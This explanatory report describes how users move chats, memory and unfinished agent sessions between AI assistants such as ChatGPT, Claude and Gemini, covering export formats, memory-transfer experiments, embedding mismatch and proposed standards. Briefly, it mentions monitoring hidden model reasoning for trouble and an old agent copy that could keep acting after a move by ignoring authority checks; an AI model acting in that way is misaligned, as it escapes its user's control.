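The uploaded chats contain far more than a summary, but they are unsorted. If a user translated a term one way in her first year and changed her mind in the second, Gemini receives both decisions and has to determine which still applies. A good summary would contain only the later one. But a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so the summary may include facts missing from the uploaded chats. Someone moving to Gemini can use both methods and probably should.

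With either method she would have to reconnect Gmail, although this is easy with Gemini because Google runs both. Sanglaji's announcement presents the imported chats as an addition to what Gemini can already draw, with a user's permission, from her Gmail, Photos and search history.

Google saves imported chats in the user's account activity record and may use them to train its models, so the translator could share two years of her clients' confidential contracts more widely than she intended. She can delete the imported chats, or use a redaction tool to leave some out before importing.

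Moving in the other direction is harder. A Claude user who switches to ChatGPT can paste in a summary and ask ChatGPT to remember it, but OpenAI has no tool that turns a rival's archive into ChatGPT conversations. It doesn't offer one for moving between two ChatGPT accounts either. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says users can upload the exported file to a new chat for ChatGPT to consult, but this doesn't restore the old conversations as separate chats. When the user brad_wang asked for a way to merge accounts in *Feature Request*, on OpenAI's forum, the reply offered the same workaround and said the team would log the request, including the transfer of chats, memory, projects and settings.

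### Is the export complete, and can a rival read it?

In June 2026 Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, criticized these arrangements in *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable*. His main complaints were that companies don't document their export files and keep changing them, that few services can import much, and that users can't tell whether an export contains everything the assistant remembers.

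OpenAI's help pages support the complaint that export files change. ChatGPT exports used to include chat.html, a page for reading conversations, and now include a different viewer, index.html. Small exports hold all conversations in conversations.json, while larger ones may split them into numbered files. A rival's import tool that looked only for conversations.json could therefore work for light users but fail for people with the longest histories.

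OpenAI has partly addressed the complaint about documentation. Its new viewer explains what the data means and runs in the user's browser without uploading anything. That should help the translator find a conversation, but a rival's engineers need more exact documentation, such as a full list of the labels in the file and notice before those labels change.

Some users can move their archive from ChatGPT or Claude to Gemini, and Google's instructions from April 2026 explain step by step how to upload it. However, Google had excluded people in Berlin and London, and Claude accepts a pasted summary but has no tool for importing an archive. Some accounts of Bankston's critique overstate the problem, including one summary that claims no platform can import a rival's archive. The Data Transfer Initiative cites Bankston for the view that companies could do more, "especially when it comes to imports",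 and mentions Google's import instructions in the same paragraph.

His doubt about completeness is justified for ChatGPT. OpenAI says the ZIP file includes "your chat history and other relevant account data", but doesn't mention memory. The older saved notes left traces in the conversations, so Dash and colleagues could count them in people's data. The newer background profile may leave none, and its summary on the settings page is incomplete. A departing user can therefore collect the chats, the summary and ChatGPT's own description of what it remembers, but she can't be sure she has everything.

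Claude's users are better off because they can ask Claude to write out its memory word for word and check the result against the full list in their settings, but they still have to copy the text by hand.

### Unfinished work that only one company can read

Moving an agent in the middle of a job is harder than moving facts and old conversations. Suppose the translator has asked an agent to find out how Canadian courts interpret a particular liability clause. It has searched the web, read 40 pages, and handed part of the work to helper agents. She now wants a different company's model to finish.

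Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) argues that moving a session from one assistant to another is becoming harder. Earendil makes software for developers who use AI models from several companies, so it has a commercial interest in easy switching between them. It defines a session as everything that happened in one piece of work: the instructions, the messages, and what the agent's tools did and found. The user's computer used to hold nearly all of this as readable text, but the user's copy increasingly has gaps that only the original provider can fill.

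Users can't move a model's full reasoning to another assistant. Before it answers, a model typically writes out intermediate steps, which the big companies don't show in full. OpenAI can return these steps to the user's software in encrypted form. The software sends the encrypted text back with the next request, and OpenAI decrypts it so that its model can continue from where it left off. Anthropic does something similar, and the readable version it offers is a summary written by another model. If the translator gave the encrypted text to a rival's model, that model couldn't use it.

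Search results transfer only in part. When the agent uses the provider's own search tool, the translator gets an answer, some citations, and perhaps a list of web addresses, but not the passages the model read. If she asks the new model to recheck a disputed figure in the third source, it can open the page, but the page may have changed, and the new model has no record of which part the old one relied on.

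On long jobs, the record eventually becomes too big for the model's context window, so the software replaces the earlier part with a condensed version, a step developers call compaction. Some providers return this version in a form that only they can decrypt. They may also encrypt the instructions that the main agent gives its helpers. The translator could then have all of the agent's final answers without knowing what the agent had told its helpers to do.

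Finally, the provider may store the session on its own servers and give the user only a reference number. OpenAI's service for developers keeps responses for at least 30 days by default. Google's equivalent keeps them for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. A program that saves only the user's messages and the final answers has to retrieve everything else from the provider, and a rival can't use the reference number to retrieve the session. References to uploaded files work the same way.

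Providers have reasons to keep sessions on their servers and encrypt the model's reasoning. If the server keeps the session, the user's software doesn't have to resend the whole record with every request, and the model can pick up its earlier reasoning and tool results. Encryption helps customers who don't want the provider to store their data, because OpenAI can briefly decrypt the reasoning, use it, and keep no copy. Earendil accepts that this is better for privacy than storing the conversation, but points out that the encryption hides the reasoning from the user and not from OpenAI. The reasoning could also be sent to the user and back in plain text.

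So the companies must have other reasons for keeping the reasoning secret. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its first reasoning model, cites the user experience, competitive advantage, and the possibility of monitoring the model's unedited reasoning for signs of trouble. A rival that could read the reasoning could use it to train a competing model. Moving the reasoning also has technical limits. Anthropic tells developers to remove reasoning blocks when they switch between its models, so even a customer who stays with the company can't take them along.

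These arguments are much weaker for search results, which mostly come from other people's websites. Earendil proposes that providers let users export the search terms, the passages the model received, and the time it received them. The new model could then work from the same evidence without receiving any private reasoning.

Earendil asks only that another model be able to understand the record and take over after the user has cut off the old provider, not that it continue exactly as the first would have. It also thinks people should be able to see what the model saw, work out later why an agent did something, and find and delete every copy on the provider's servers. Someone who leaves because an agent misbehaved may care more about these abilities than about finishing the job.

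The damage to the translator's research is limited, because she keeps any finished documents and another agent can repeat the searches, though this takes time and money. Developers can avoid part of the problem by turning off storage on the provider's servers and running searches with their own tools, which record what they find. Someone using a ready-made app usually depends on its developer to have done this.

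### Why challengers build import tools

Google and Anthropic have made it easier to leave ChatGPT, while OpenAI has done less to help users switch to it. ChatGPT's position as the most widely used assistant in 2025 helps explain the difference.

Suppose that of every 100 people who use an assistant, 60 use ChatGPT and 20 use each of two challengers. A challenger that builds a tool to import ChatGPT's files can offer 60 people an easy move. OpenAI would have to do the same work for each challenger's files, and each tool would reach only 20 people. If one in twenty of the people reached switches, the challenger gains three customers from its tool, and OpenAI gains one from each of its own.

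Better exports have the opposite effect. If they lead one in twenty of each company's users to leave, OpenAI loses three people and each challenger loses one. Nicholas makes the same point about dominant companies in software markets generally.

The pasted summary is even easier for a challenger to support. The challenger needs no agreement with OpenAI and no knowledge of its files, because ChatGPT writes the summary in ordinary text that the new model can read. OpenAI's help page currently tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, though OpenAI could in principle train ChatGPT to refuse such requests.

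Incentives don't explain everything. OpenAI gains no advantage over rivals by making it hard to move chats between two ChatGPT accounts, so it may have had other priorities. It could also offer a version of the pasted summary at almost no expense, so even a small gain could make that worthwhile.

The challengers aren't necessarily committed to openness either. Fabric, which wants to connect all these services, observes that a company has less reason to share what it knows about someone as its product gets better at using that knowledge. Fabric was still working with Google to make Gemini data available through the API Google provides for transferring other kinds of data. If Gemini overtook ChatGPT, Google would have more users to lose and fewer to win, and its announcement doesn't commit it to keeping the import tool.

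## Does memory written by one model work for another?

Pasting ChatGPT's summary of a user into Claude or Gemini helps only if the new model can use notes that another model wrote. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this usually works for facts. More information tends to be lost earlier, when the first model selects what to write down.

The most controlled experiment is *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026). It separates the writer, the model that turns a history into stored memory, from the reader, the model that later uses it. When a user changes assistants, a new model reads the memory that the old model wrote.

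### One history in four formats

Goyal and Ray generated 48 artificial histories and stored each one in four ways. The first is a full transcript, which the reader goes through for every question. If a history mentions that Project A is due on Friday, the transcript keeps that sentence where it occurred. In the second format, software cuts the transcript into short chunks, searches them by embedding, and gives the reader the eight closest matches.

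In the third format, the writer summarizes the history as notes, and may record the deadline, merge it with something else or leave it out. The fourth is a knowledge graph with a fixed schema, like a form that is the same for every model. The writer fills in "Project A, deadline, Friday", but can't record anything the form has no place for.

Each history came with 160 questions, including ones about plain facts, facts that changed and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so a model couldn't know them from training and had almost no chance of guessing them. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes and graphs, then answered questions using its own and the other's.

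To measure what survives a move, Goyal and Ray compare the reader's score using inherited memory with its score using memory it wrote itself:

retained performance = (score with inherited memory − chance) / (score with own memory − chance)

Suppose a model scores 0.40 with inherited notes and 0.50 with its own, and chance is zero. Its retained performance is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, or 80% of the benefit. If guessing alone would score 0.25, subtracting that from both scores gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. A value above 1 means the inherited notes work better than the model's own.

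### The writer mattered more than the reader

| Memory | Llama's score as reader | Qwen's score as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 71% | 91% |
| Searchable chunks | 53% | 56% |
| Notes by Llama | 38% | 34% |
| Notes by Qwen | 48% | 47% |
| Graph by Llama | 85% | 99% |
| Graph by Qwen | 84% | 99% |

Both models scored about the same with Qwen's notes, and both did worse with Llama's. Llama scored 9.91 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, a retained performance of about 1.26. Qwen scored 13.28 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, a retained performance of about 0.72. The 1.26 shows only that Qwen's notes were better than Llama's poor ones, because Llama did far better with the full transcript than with either set of notes.

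Qwen wrote better notes than Llama. In an early check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence the questions required, while Llama's longer notes kept 64.5%. To find out where the rest of the errors came from, Goyal and Ray gave the reading model first the right note and then the original passage, and measured how much each step helped. They estimated that about 80% of the shortfall with notes arose during writing. Having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in Qwen's style didn't help, so unfamiliar wording was probably not the main problem. It may have contributed, because Qwen did slightly worse than Llama with Llama's notes despite being much better at reading transcripts.

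With the fixed schema, changing which model wrote the memory moved the average score by only 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama filled in the schema about as well as Qwen did, presumably because it specified what to record. But Goyal and Ray had based the schema on the fields of their own artificial events, so it had a place for everything that mattered. Writing a schema in advance for everything a person might tell an assistant would be much harder.

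### Repairing a bad set of notes

A new model can't restore details missing from the notes it inherits, such as a deadline. Goyal and Ray counted a repair to those notes as successful if it brought the new model to at least 90% of its score with fresh memory of its own. When the model had only the old notes to work from, repairs failed for all 48 histories in both directions.

Rewriting the notes apparently did harm when they passed from Qwen to Llama. Llama already scored better on average with Qwen's notes than with its own, but after rewriting them, it never reached the 90% target. In a related test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. Claude, which also rewrites pasted summaries, is a far more capable model, but a user would still be wise to keep the original text.

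Given the raw history, Qwen rebuilt the memory in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama succeeded in none because it reached its output length limit before finishing, though a higher limit might have helped. Keeping the history makes repair possible, but only if the new model is able to rebuild the memory from it.

### Which predictions held up?

Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions and decided to count an effect only if it was clearly larger than five points. Two of the predictions met that threshold. Repair from the raw history beat repair from the notes alone by 8.9 points on average, and a fully rebuilt search index beat a half-rebuilt one by 6.95 points.

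The other two predictions failed. Goyal and Ray had expected notes to lose performance after a change of writer, and to lose more than the knowledge graph. Averaged over both directions, the estimated losses were slightly below zero (−1.47 and −1.51 points), because Llama's gain cancelled out Qwen's loss. None of the four predictions covered the difference between the two directions, which is the study's most striking result.

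The study also covers only one pair of models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters and well behind the best models of 2026. A stronger model would probably leave less out of the memory it writes. The questions had exact answers, so they could test whether a memory kept a deadline or a client's name, but not the tone a client prefers. Every history was short enough for the models to read in full, but years of real conversations might not be. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a move from ChatGPT to Claude. But the point that one model can't recover what another left out of the memory should hold for models of any size.

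### Why a search index doesn't transfer

Memory search can return the wrong notes if the stored embeddings came from a different model. An embedding gives a text a position, like a grid reference on a map, and training gives each embedding model a different map. Suppose an old model uses two numbers and places a note about gluten at (1, 0) and a note about the gym at (0, 1). If a new model places texts about food near (0, 1), a question about dinner embedded with the new model will match the old note about the gym. The software reports no error because both models use two numbers.

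In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) embedded the same texts with several models and measured how similar the results were, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For models built on different base models, the average similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04. When they used one model's embedding to search for the same text among 8,192 embeddings from another, the correct match ranked around 4,100th, no better than chance. With three models built on the same base model, the search found nearly every match.

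Even two versions of one embedding model can be too different to mix. When Goyal and Ray upgraded a model from version 1.0 to 1.5, the two versions' embeddings had a similarity of 0.904. Rebuilding the whole index raised the accuracy of answers by 11.90 points, while rebuilding half raised it by only 4.96.

Software can learn to translate between the two maps. Jha and colleagues' translator usually picked out the right text from thousands, though it had never seen the same text embedded by both models. But finding the same text again is easier than finding the text that answers a question. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes translating each new question into the old model's map, so that a company can keep its existing index. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of translator, which almost never did better than the old model. In one typical upgrade, the old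 model found 83% of the relevant documents and the new one found 88%. The best translator found about 56%, so the company would have done better to keep the old model.

This matters to companies with hundreds of millions of documents, which can take days to re-embed. One person's memory is tiny by comparison. In Goyal and Ray's test, re-embedding repaired the index for every history and typically cost 1.3 cents. A user who is leaving therefore needs the text of her memories, from which the new company can make its own embeddings.

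### Lessons from another model's work

Agents also store lessons about how to do a job. Unlike a fact such as a deadline, a method that suits one model may not suit another. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the lessons that a 32-billion-parameter version had drawn from solving problems. On a set of math problems, the smaller model scored 52.2% with no memory, 60.0% with its own lessons, and 50.6% with the larger model's. On a programming test, the larger model's lessons lowered the smaller model's score from 42.7% to 34.1%.

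The researchers think this happens because such lessons mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that wrote them. For example, a large model might write that it can safely skip steps in algebra, which would be bad advice for a small model that makes mistakes when it skips them.

The proposed method has both models attempt the same problem, compares the better attempt with the worse one, and stores only the rule that explains the difference. With this shared memory, the smaller model scored 67.0% on the math problems and 74.4% on the programming test. But the method needs both models to work through problems with known answers, which a company could arrange but a user moving her own memory probably couldn't.

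Larger models have had better results with each other's lessons. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents used lessons from a different kind of programming task. The test with models closest to the frontier is *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large dealt with simulated bank customers. The table gives average scores, which can be compared only within a row.

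| Study | Reader | No memory | Another model's memory | Own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 36.3% | 45.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% or 52.8% | 54.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
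| Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 49.5% |
| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | 23.7% |

In the banking test, each model faced the same 97 tasks four times. When a model failed a task, the researchers showed it the correct actions, and it saved a rule for that situation. The last column gives each model's score in the fourth round, when its memory was fullest. Each model then received the other's finished rules. Sonnet improved even with rules from Mistral, a much weaker model, and Mistral did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own, much as Llama did with Qwen's notes.

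This is encouraging, but the rules contained the solutions to tasks that the model reading them was then given. The test shows that one model can follow another's correct instructions, which is easier than applying them to new tasks. The researchers ran each condition once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

Two other papers report small effects. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Claude made fewer errors in correcting speech transcripts (6.08% instead of 6.68%) when it used a memory written by a MiniMax model. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters scored a little over one point higher with other models' memories, while larger models scored about the same or slightly lower.

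### Preferences and personal training

Much of what an assistant knows about a person concerns their taste. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a profile of a user from their past choices. Other models then used the profile to predict what the user would choose next.

One of these readers was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On the kind of data the trained model had been trained on, GPT-OSS-20B correctly picked the reply a user would prefer 69.9% of the time with the trained model's profiles and 47.4% of the time with profiles it had written itself. On unfamiliar data, the trained model's profiles had an advantage of less than one percentage point. A model trained to write profiles can therefore help another model, but perhaps only with users like those in its training data.

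Profiles transferred between models more easily than between subjects. A profile based on conversations predicted which news stories people would choose 74.9% of the time, but one based on news clicks predicted which replies they would prefer only 51.1% of the time, about the same as chance. The tests recombined existing datasets, so nobody has yet shown that the results hold for people who change assistants.

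Some systems store a user's preferences as numbers instead of text. A phone, for example, can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to the phone's owner. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an adapter when the phone's main model changes, using 19 people's habits in tagging films. Starting again with a general adapter lowered accuracy by 12.1 to 15.4 points. In one upgrade, the new model had the same structure as the old one, so the old adapter still loaded, but copying it to the new model lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

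The researchers got around this by having the old personalized model tag the films again and training the new model to give the same answers. After three upgrades to a new generation of model, accuracy was between 0.3 points lower and 1.9 points higher than before. The phone needed the old model for this, but not the owner's original tags. Someone leaving ChatGPT can't take its model with her. She can only question it before she goes, which is roughly what she does when she asks for a summary.

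Researchers have also proposed converting the numbers directly. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this for adapters, moving them between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without further training, and *Don't Start Over* (2026) does something similar for personalized prompts made of numbers. But when the phone study's researchers implemented a related method for one upgrade, the new model tagged 8.9% of films correctly, compared with 26.3% when it had no adapter.

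### A summary or the full history?

The case for taking the full history is that later models can't recover what a summary leaves out. If the translator who leaves ChatGPT takes only a summary, any terms it omits are lost to her next assistant. With her old conversations, the new assistant can look up those terms or write better notes, and a stronger model can try again next year. If she distrusts the old model, she can also have the new one work from her own messages instead of the old model's summary.

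A long history isn't always the best form of memory for a model. When Kim and colleagues gave a coding agent memories from unrelated tasks, its average score rose from 52.3% to 56.0% with short general lessons, but only to 53.4% with raw logs. In one case, the agent followed an old log too closely and ran into an error. Liu and colleagues gave the same small model either raw histories or text profiles. It chose replies in the user's preferred style 86% of the time with profiles and 42% with raw histories. But raw histories worked better for predicting which films people would like, scoring 89% against 76% for profiles.

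Rebuilding memory also takes computing time. The system in *MIGRO* (2026) avoids the 740 processing steps of a rebuild by passing its existing memory to the next model. The extra computation is probably small for one person, but a company importing millions of histories would notice it.

A departing user should therefore take both the summary and the history if she can. Even if the new assistant accepts only a summary, she should save the history somewhere safe before closing the old account.

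She can then test the new assistant by asking it questions that the old one could answer. Goyal and Ray tried a short test of this kind, using 20 of their 160 questions. It predicted the score on the rest to within about 10 points on average, which is accurate enough to detect a move that has gone badly wrong, but not the loss of a few details.

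## Would a common format or a user-held memory store solve the problem?

Several groups have proposed designs to replace the pasted summary with something more dependable. These designs solve much of the technical problem, but none can move memory that an AI company refuses to release. The big companies have widely adopted only one, the Model Context Protocol, which lets their assistants import data but doesn't require the companies to export any memory.

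Suppose the translator who used ChatGPT for two years wants Claude to follow her 300 decisions about legal terms. The proposals offer three ways to arrange this.

| Design | How the terms reach Claude | Who has them afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file format | ChatGPT exports a file, and she uploads it to Claude once | Anthropic, and OpenAI until it deletes its copy |
| Standing connection | Claude requests the relevant terms from ChatGPT each time it needs them | OpenAI, and Anthropic for whatever Claude requests |
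| User-held store | Claude requests the relevant terms from a store she controls | The store, and Anthropic for whatever Claude requests |

A standing connection between ChatGPT and Claude suits someone who wants to use both, because a correction made in one can reach the other. It is a poor choice for someone who distrusts OpenAI, because she would have to keep her ChatGPT account open and each request from Claude would reveal something about her work to OpenAI.

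### A common format for conversations

The Data Transfer Initiative started with chat histories, which its executive director calls the most concrete and immediate use (Riley, 2025, *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*). The initiative's AI Conversation Schema covers messages, context and metadata such as message dates (Data Transfer Initiative, *AI & Data Portability*).

Inflection adopted the format in August 2024 for its assistant, Pi. In *The Future of Pi*, White promised exports that would be documented, searchable as plain text and digitally signed. The signature lets another company check that the file came from Pi and is unaltered, but not that it is complete.

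Inflection is still the only adopter the Data Transfer Initiative names, and it had less to lose from users leaving than most companies. When it announced that it was adopting the format, it also said it was concentrating on business customers and would limit how many messages Pi's free users could send. In *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024), the Initiative hoped the format would help those users move to another assistant, but noted that other companies had no structured way to import it.

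A separate project, Portable AI Memory, can be used without waiting for companies to cooperate. Its *Conversations Schema* converts exports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI into one format and preserves branches. If a user edits an earlier question, the conversation splits in two, and a format designed for a simple list of messages could lose one version. But the project's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* warns that OpenAI doesn't support the format and may change its export files without notice.

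AI may make a common format less necessary. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) points out that companies don't have to agree on a format if an assistant can make sense of any file. The Initiative's *IETF Work Related to Personal Data Portability* (2026) adds that having AI write a translator between two similar formats is easier than getting everyone to accept a single format, though a standard is more stable and handles unusual cases better.

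An AI can convert the memory by rewriting it or by writing a program to do the conversion. A model that rewrites 300 terms may drop some, as the small models did in Goyal and Ray's experiment. A conversion program copies every term the same way each time, and engineers can test it. Neither method can recover anything the old company left out of the file.

### Portable Memory and the fields nobody else understands

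Memory is harder to standardize than conversations, because one product may store it as free text, another as a network of linked facts, and a third as a chat log. *Memory Belongs to the User* (2026), by Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia of the software company MacPaw, proposes a format for all of these, called Portable Memory.

An export in this format is a folder of text files that the user can open in an ordinary editor. The format has 15 standard record types, including dated events, facts, documents, procedures, and a short core profile that the assistant should see in every conversation. A new fact supersedes an old one without erasing it. If the translator once wrote "customer" for *Auftraggeber* and later settled on "client", her next assistant could tell which decision was current. The files contain the original text, and each new assistant makes its own embeddings from it.

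A format with a fixed list of record types would normally lose anything its designers hadn't thought of. Portable Memory therefore requires software to keep any field or record type it doesn't recognize and include it unchanged in the next export. In one of the paper's examples, a note carries a score of 0.92 that the standard doesn't define. If ChatGPT had attached that score, Claude might have no use for it but would still have to store it. The translator could then return to ChatGPT, or move to a third assistant that could use the score, without losing it.

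This rule prevents data loss, but a rival can't necessarily use the preserved data, whereas it could use the labeled fields in Goyal and Ray's fixed schema. A company could comply with the format and still store its most valuable inferences in a record that only its own software can interpret.

Portable Memory also includes a record of each deletion, called a tombstone, in the export. Suppose the translator deletes a note about her daughter's school, then loads an older backup that still contains it. Importing software must apply the tombstone before it adds anything, so the note stays deleted. The tombstone also lists the facts, links and embeddings that the software removed with the note. This makes it possible to test whether a product deletes everything it should, but a company could still have a copy that it didn't list.

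MacPaw has written two versions of the software, one in Python and one in Swift. Each can import the other's files and export them again with every byte unchanged, so the two must agree even on whether to write a number as 1 or 1.0. These tests show that the files can be moved intact, but they don't show that the files improve an assistant's answers. The paper acknowledges that both versions have the same author and that the only product using the format is MacPaw's own memory system, Mnemos.

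MacPaw's software can also convert Claude's memory files and ChatGPT's exported conversations. But the profile ChatGPT writes in the background may not be in those conversations, and a better format can't add it.

Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues also describe a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has much in common with their own design, including text-based files, levels of compliance and rules for erasing data. Separate groups have arrived at similar designs, so the technical problem is probably well understood. But users need companies to choose the same design, and so far there are several designs with nearly identical names.

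### Connecting assistants through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for building a separate connection to every source.

The Data Transfer Initiative explains how an AI app can use tools from other services. A service such as GitHub runs a program called a server, which offers a list of tools. The user's AI app, called the client, fetches this list and puts it in the model's context window along with the user's message. To use a tool, the model writes a specially marked request. The app intercepts the request, sends it to the server, and gives the result to the model.

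An assistant's memory could run as a server that other assistants can search. If ChatGPT ran one, Claude could search it for the German word *Auftraggeber* and receive the user's translation note, "client, never customer". *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that assistants should offer this, either directly or through a separate hub that holds a user's memory from several apps. Memory servers already existed at the time, but there was no standard for what they should offer, how users should give consent, or what security they needed.

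MCP has been widely adopted. By August 2025 there were more than 5,000 MCP servers, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support the protocol even though a competitor invented it. But an assistant that acts as a client only draws on other companies' services. To make ChatGPT's memory portable through MCP, OpenAI would also have to run a server and decide what to release through it. Moure and colleagues recognize this limit and note that platforms such as Slack, Reddit and Facebook restrict outside access to their data.

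Users could also use MCP for a one-time transfer. The Data Transfer Initiative suggests connecting an agent to both services and telling it to copy the data across, though the company running the agent might then also see the data.

In email, the connection people use every day can also help them leave a provider. The Initiative's Lisa Dusseault has twice changed email providers using IMAP, a standard that lets different email programs read the same mailbox. She used one program to copy all her mail to her laptop and then upload it to the new provider. Because people use IMAP every day, they notice quickly if it breaks. A company has less reason to maintain an export file that most customers will never request.

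### A store that the user controls

The Human Context Protocol would keep a person's preferences outside any one assistant. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is developing it in collaboration with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab. Its server sits between the assistants and the software that stores the memory, and works with any version of either. It gives an assistant three tools, one to describe the kinds of preferences in the store, one to search the preferences and one to update them.

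Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) sets out a fuller design. It came from a workshop that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence held with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Suppose the translator asks Claude to draft an email to a client:

1. Claude asks the store for information relevant to the email.
2. The store checks whether she has allowed Claude to see information about her work.
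3. It selects what the task needs, such as the client's preferred tone, and leaves out her daughter's school.
4. It records which assistant received what, and when.
5. If she tells Claude that the client now wants a less formal style, Claude can send the change back to the store.

The store labels what she said separately from what a model inferred, so she can see and correct the inferences. To change assistants, she withdraws Claude's permission and gives it to another company's assistant, without having to export anything.

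Earlier personal data stores made slow progress because, according to the workshop report, running one's own storage was difficult, few services worked with it, and adding data took continual effort. By its account, language models should help because people already tell assistants about themselves in ordinary words, and because agents that work across several apps need a shared source of information. This makes a store easier to fill and more useful, but it doesn't give an AI company a reason to rely on the store instead of its own memory. The protocol's designers have built a prototype, but the lab still lists a reference implementation, a working version for other developers to follow, as a goal.

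### Does lock-in move to the store?

A central store can make it easier to leave an assistant but harder to leave the store itself. Suppose someone uses three assistants and would lose $6 worth of time and functionality if she lost the memory in any one of them. If all three rely on a single store, she can leave any of them and lose almost nothing. But if she can't export the store's contents, she could lose $18 worth by leaving its operator.

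The danger is greatest if the operator is also an AI company. Stanford HAI warns that if a few leading AI companies run the memory layer, switching providers will become harder, and schools and clinics will have to rent access to information about the people they serve. A store therefore needs an export format too. Portable Memory could be that format, since its files don't depend on specific storage software.

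Keeping the store on the user's device would avoid some of this dependence. But most memory systems use models on outside companies' computers to summarize and search memories, so those companies see sensitive information too. The workshop report recommends training small models to do this work locally and using larger ones only with the user's permission.

Even a perfect user-held store can't stop an assistant's provider from building its own memory. Before Claude can use the client's preferences, the store must send them to Anthropic's computers, which also process the rest of the conversation. Withdrawing Claude's permission prevents new requests without erasing what Anthropic has already received. The store's log records what Claude requested but can't show what Anthropic did with that information afterward.

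The provider can also draw its own conclusions from the conversations. The Human Context Protocol has a tool for sending updates to the store, but the assistant's developer can decide how fully to use it. After a year, Claude might have much more information about the translator than the store does. She would then be partly locked in again, because a new assistant connected to the store would serve her less well. Turning off the assistant's built-in memory would help, if the provider allows it and the assistant still works well without it.

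### Moving a whole agent

Moving an agent that runs errands involves more than moving its memory. If the translator copies her bill-paying agent to another company's system and the old copy keeps running, both could pay the same bill.

Portable Agent Memory, a proposal by Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues, would let one agent send another a snapshot of its memory that the recipient can verify. It identifies each item by a code calculated from the item's contents, so any change is detectable. It can also limit which parts of the memory another agent may use.

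*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to move an agent's identity, memory and code together, along with the authority to continue its work. The design treats the model, the program that runs it, the computer and the chat app as replaceable. During a move, the old copy of the agent stops accepting work and the system saves its state. The new computer checks the saved files, connects a model and the necessary accounts, and loads the agent. The new copy then receives a higher authority number, and software that follows the protocol rejects instructions with the old number.

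Zhao and Zhao tested this with their own open-source agent, Enoch. They moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory and list of 22 past tasks survived.

In another test, agents started a small calculation with Codex, continued it with Muse, and returned to Codex. A qualifying run and five more round trips all succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that stayed on Codex. In another run, the researchers killed the program while it was waiting for Muse to reply. The agent recovered, finished the task once, and rejected a late reply to the original request.

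The tasks were very simple. In the Muse test, the agent added three whole numbers and multiplied the result, and a person supervised the exchange. The tests show that an agent's records and unfinished work can survive a move, but not that the agent behaves the same way with a different model. The authority numbers don't stop an old copy from acting if it ignores them and still has working passwords. Slack and Telegram don't check the numbers, so a user who distrusted the old copy would have to cancel its access to each account.

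The design works best for people who already control their agent's code and rent a model to run it. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a finished product doesn't have that code to move. An independent agent may also perform worse. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that companies train their models to work with their own software, and that these models often do worse with generic alternatives.

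### Will companies agree on a standard without a law?

There is a reasonable case that companies will adopt a common format voluntarily. Challengers gain users by making imports easy, and Riley argues that openness currently benefits everyone because the market is still growing and changing quickly. MCP spread without a law requiring it. AI also makes conversion software cheaper to write, so companies don't have to settle every detail before they start. Users may also be starting to demand portability. In March 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative observed that people were choosing AI services for their values as well as their performance, and looking for ways to take their data with them.

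MCP is a weak precedent for memory. Connecting an assistant to outside services improves a company's own product, but releasing its users' memory improves a rival's. Email isn't a close parallel either, because an email service that couldn't reach people on other services would be of little use, whereas ChatGPT works well without sharing its memory with Claude.

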